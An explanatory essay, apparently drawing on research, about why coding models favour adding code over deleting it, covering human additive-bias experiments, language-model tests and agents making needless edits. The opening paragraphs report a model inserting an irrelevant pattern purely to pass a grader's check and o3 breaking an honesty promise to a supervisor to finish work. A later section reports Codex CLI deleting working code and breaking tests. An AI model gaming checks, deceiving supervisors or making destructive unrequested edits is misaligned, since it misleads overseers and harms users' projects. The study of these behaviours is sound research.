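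In one of the paper's examples, a model found a file in its workspace that checked submissions for a certain pattern of text processing. The model added that pattern to its program, although the pattern had nothing to do with the task and served only to satisfy the check. Højmark and colleagues chose this example because it was striking, so it isn't evidence of how often models do this.

The effect also appeared outside coding style. In another task, the model had promised a supervisor it would be honest but could finish the work only by breaking that promise. A late version of o3 broke it 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finished work, and 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

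The risk of breaking code could also work through beliefs of this kind. A model might avoid deleting code because it expects hidden tests to depend on that code, even in a project where no test does. To check this with the same method, researchers could tell one copy of a model that graders look for obsolete code left in place, tell another that graders look only for broken behavior, and compare how much each deletes. If the difference grew during training on test results, the model's expectations about graders would be part of the reason it keeps old code.

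## Additive habits that tests did not cause

In 2021, Gabrielle Adams, Benjamin Converse and two colleagues at the University of Virginia reported in *Nature* that people trying to improve an object, a text or a plan usually add to it, even when removing something would work better. Language models learn from human writing, so a coding model could have picked up the same habit before anyone rewarded it for passing tests.

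### A Lego roof and a grid of squares

In one experiment, researchers showed people a Lego structure whose flat roof rested on a single block at one corner, above a small figure. Participants could earn a dollar by making the roof strong enough to hold a brick. As Converse explains in UVA Today's *New UVA Study Finds That Less Is More*, most people first thought of adding three more supports, at ten cents each. If they removed the block instead, the roof dropped onto the wide pillar below and they kept the whole dollar.

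Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense* gives the results for two groups:

| What participants heard | Removed the block |
|---|---|
| Each added piece costs ten cents | 40 of 98 (41%) |
| The same, and removing pieces is free | 60 of 99 (61%) |

Both groups paid for added pieces, so the experiment doesn't show how much the charge affected their choices. Still, most people in the first group missed or passed over the free solution, even though adding pieces cost them money. When the researchers quizzed them, people in both groups knew that removal was free, so the reminder given to the second group contained no new information. If participants had considered removing the block and judged it too risky, the reminder should have made little difference. Adams and colleagues concluded that many hadn't thought of removing it.

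In another experiment, people had to make a grid pattern symmetrical by shading or erasing squares. Of 94 participants, 73 added squares, 18 removed them and three kept the same number. In a version where removing squares was the better solution, people who had three practice rounds removed squares more often than people who had none, and distracted people removed them less often. The only good exceptions the researchers found to this tendency to add involved very odd ingredients, such as liver in a grilled cheese sandwich.

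### How general the human preference is

The materials may have exaggerated the effect. In *More Instructions Make Fewer Subtractions* (2021), Fischer, Winter and colleagues point out that the instructions to the first Lego group mentioned adding but not removing. The figure also drew attention to the front of the structure, where adding was the only option. In the grids, 63% of the squares started out white, which made the green squares look like the pattern and the white ones like empty space to fill.

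Juvrud, Myers and Nyström (2024), in *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task*, repeated both tasks with 55 adults, varying the order in which the Lego instructions mentioned adding and removing. The order made no difference, though a study this small could miss a moderate effect. They found no overall preference for adding in the grids that didn't suggest a shape to complete. In the Lego task, most of the people who added blocks were American, and most of those who only removed blocks were Swedish.

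A larger replication also gave mixed results. *Individual Differences in Subtractive Thinking and Creative Problem-Solving* (Martinez, Koff and George, 2024) tested 252 young adults in the United States. Only 20% proposed removing something from the Lego structure, but participants removed squares in about 75% of the grids, where removal took the fewest clicks. The researchers suspect that their participants, who worked under supervision on video calls, paid closer attention than those in the original study.

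Juvrud and colleagues also found that success can teach people to add or to remove. In a computer game, players opened doors by putting blocks on a detector or taking them off. After several rooms where only one method worked, adults tended to use it again in a room where either would work. An outcome reward could shape a model's habits in a similar way, but players learned to remove as well as to add, depending on which had opened the earlier doors.

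### Words for more and words for better

*More is Better* (Winter, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) found that English favors addition. In a large collection of American English, words for increasing things, such as "add" and "more", occur more often than words for decreasing them, such as "subtract" and "less".

Words for improvement are also more closely linked to addition than to subtraction. Fischer and colleagues measured this with latent semantic analysis, which scores two words as similar if they appear in similar texts. "Improve" scored 0.22 with "addition" and 0.03 with "subtraction", while "change" scored 0.22 and 0.16, a much smaller gap. A model that learns which words go together could therefore come to associate improving something with adding to it. When Winter and colleagues asked GPT-3, an early language model, about adding, it replied that "Adding something to something else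 usually makes it better", according to the World Economic Forum's *English language pushes everyone* (2023).

Word counts are weak evidence about how a model edits code. A model could use "more" as often as people do and still delete the right lines from a program. The changes programmers make to software are a more direct source of editing habits, and word counts don't measure them. Programmers also run tests, and many have learned that deleting code can break things. A model that imitates their caution would have a habit that originated in the risk of breaking code, even though its own training reward didn't cause it.

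### Language models outside code

In *More is More*, Santagata and De Nobili (2024) gave language models tasks like those in the human experiments, asking most questions 1,000 times. In one task, the model had to turn "abb" or "abab" into a palindrome by adding or removing one letter. In another, it had to make a five-brick and a four-brick Lego tower the same height using as few pieces as possible. The researchers also asked the models to improve soup recipes of different lengths and summaries the models had written.

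| Response | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a letter to "abb" | 99.5% | 100% | 97.9% |
| Adds a letter to "abab" | 99.4% | 100% | 67.3% |
| Adds a brick | 76.4% | 100% | 1.9% |
| Only adds to a soup with 5 ingredients | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Only adds to a soup with 50 ingredients | 27.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Makes its own summary longer | 1.6% | 40.8% | not tested |

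The rates exclude most invalid answers. The Llama column shows results from a larger version of the model for the palindromes and a smaller one for the other tasks.

The paper's abstract reports that all the models significantly preferred adding, but the results are less uniform. Llama removed a brick 98% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always shortened its own summaries. Mistral 7B, a smaller model, lengthened its summaries 59% of the time. When a sandwich recipe contained banana, chocolate or pineapple, Claude and Llama usually just removed it, much as people did with the liver. GPT-3.5 Turbo often removed it and added something else.

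Asking a model one question 1,000 times measures how consistently it answers that question, not whether its habit extends to other questions. Some answers may also have a more specific cause. Llama added a letter to "abb" much more often than to "abab", perhaps partly because "Abba" is a familiar name.

These tasks didn't involve a test suite, but the models may have learned to prefer additions after their initial training on text. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both had further training to make their answers more useful to people. If the people rating those answers liked fuller ones, that training could also have encouraged additions.

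### Agents that edit code that already works

The main evidence that coding agents tend to act when they should do nothing comes from Gloaguen and colleagues. They took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and applied the developer patch before the agent started, so the original bug report given to the agent described a bug that was already fixed. The right response was to leave the program alone, though the agent could still edit tests, comments and documentation.

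The five models made needless changes to the program in 35% to 65% of tasks. This happened even though the agents could run the program and look up the change that had fixed the bug. The wording of the instructions made a large difference to the two models that the researchers studied further:

| Instruction | Needless edits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Needless edits, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 35.0% | 39.5% |
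| Edit the code to fix the bug | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, and change nothing if it is gone | 19.5% | 11.5% |

The agents needed to be told that making no change was acceptable, because checking for the bug didn't reliably prevent needless edits. In about a quarter of the runs where Sonnet saw only the bug report and made a needless edit, it had explicitly recognized that the bug was fixed.

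These rates don't show how many of the needless edits were additions, because the study counts inserted, changed and removed lines alike. A language model sorted Sonnet's actions into categories. In 87% of the runs with a needless edit, Sonnet fixed a similar problem that the report hadn't described, and in 47% it made an edit that didn't change the program's behavior. The 47% figure is probably too high, since the model used that label more often than human reviewers did. Another category covers fallbacks added to catch the reported problem, which are similar to guards, but Gloaguen and colleagues don't describe these as typical of the needless edits.

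Test-based training might have caused the tendency to act even if it did not make deletion look risky. If every training task has a fail-to-pass test, an attempt that changes nothing always fails, so the reward favors making some change, whether that means adding code or deleting it. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning caused the tendency for this reason, but they did not test the idea.

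The agents often left code alone even when it needed a change. In a second experiment, the program contained a faulty repair written by a weaker model, so the agent had to change it. Given only the bug report, Sonnet left the program alone in 71% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 77%, more often than when the bug was actually gone. They may have relied on the recorded change, which was described as a fix.

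*Termination Lag* (2026) suggests that much of agents' unneeded activity isn't editing. In successful runs, roughly a third to more than half of the steps came after the first correct patch, but only 2% to 19% of the agents' later actions were further edits to the source code. Even so, the agent broke and then repaired the patch in 3% to 31% of the runs that reached a correct one, depending on the setting.

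Needless edits can also remove a lot of code. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents on projects in which an instruction file contradicted the existing code. In 20 of 80 runs, OpenAI's Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests failed after 17 of those 20 runs. Claude Code never did this, and Codex CLI stopped doing it when the researchers added one sentence to its instructions. An agent that had learned to strongly avoid breaking tests in general should have hesitated, although the instruction file gave it a reason to make the change.

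### How an inherited habit and a reward could combine

People and chatbots also tend to add rather than remove in tasks without tests, so additive patches are weaker evidence that a model learned to add from test results. If adding and deleting earned the same reward, any habit of adding that the model already had would remain.

The two causes can also combine, in which case it would be wrong to blame the whole preference on either one. Suppose a model adds code 70% of the time before reinforcement learning, which is odds of 7 to 3. If the risk of breaking tests by deleting code then triples those odds, they become 7 to 1, and the model adds code 87.5% of the time.

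An inherited habit of adding code could also make the model harder to correct through rewards, because a model that rarely deletes code produces few successful deletions to reinforce.

### Observations that would separate the causes

To find out where a model's habit began, researchers could compare copies saved after it first learns from text (the base model), after it trains on examples of good answers, and after reinforcement learning. If the base model is already as likely to add guards as the final model, the habit probably came from the text. If the habit first appears after the second stage, the examples are a better explanation. If it grows during the third stage, reinforcement learning probably contributed, though not necessarily because deleting code risks breaking tests.

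Base models are poor agents, so if each copy of a model had to repair a whole project, the results would depend on both its preferences and its ability to use tools. Researchers could instead write two correct patches for each task, one that adds a guard and one that removes the old code, and measure the probability each copy assigns to them. Longer text usually gets a lower probability, so the useful measure is how the gap between the two patches changes from one copy to the next.

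Comparing code with other material would also help identify the cause. If reinforcement learning on code made a model add more to programs but not to recipes or essays, that would point to something specific to the coding tasks. If the model added more everywhere, the cause could be a general change in style, or a habit it learned from the tests and applied to other work.

Researchers could also test whether models overlook deletion, as people seem to, or avoid it because they expect tests to fail. They could give a model bugs that developers fixed by removing code, and tell it in some attempts that it may remove code. In other attempts, they could also tell it that no test depends on the old code. If the reminder alone led the model to make most of the deletions it otherwise left out, it had probably overlooked them. If the model deleted much more only when also told about the tests, that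 would suggest it had avoided deletion because it expected tests to fail.
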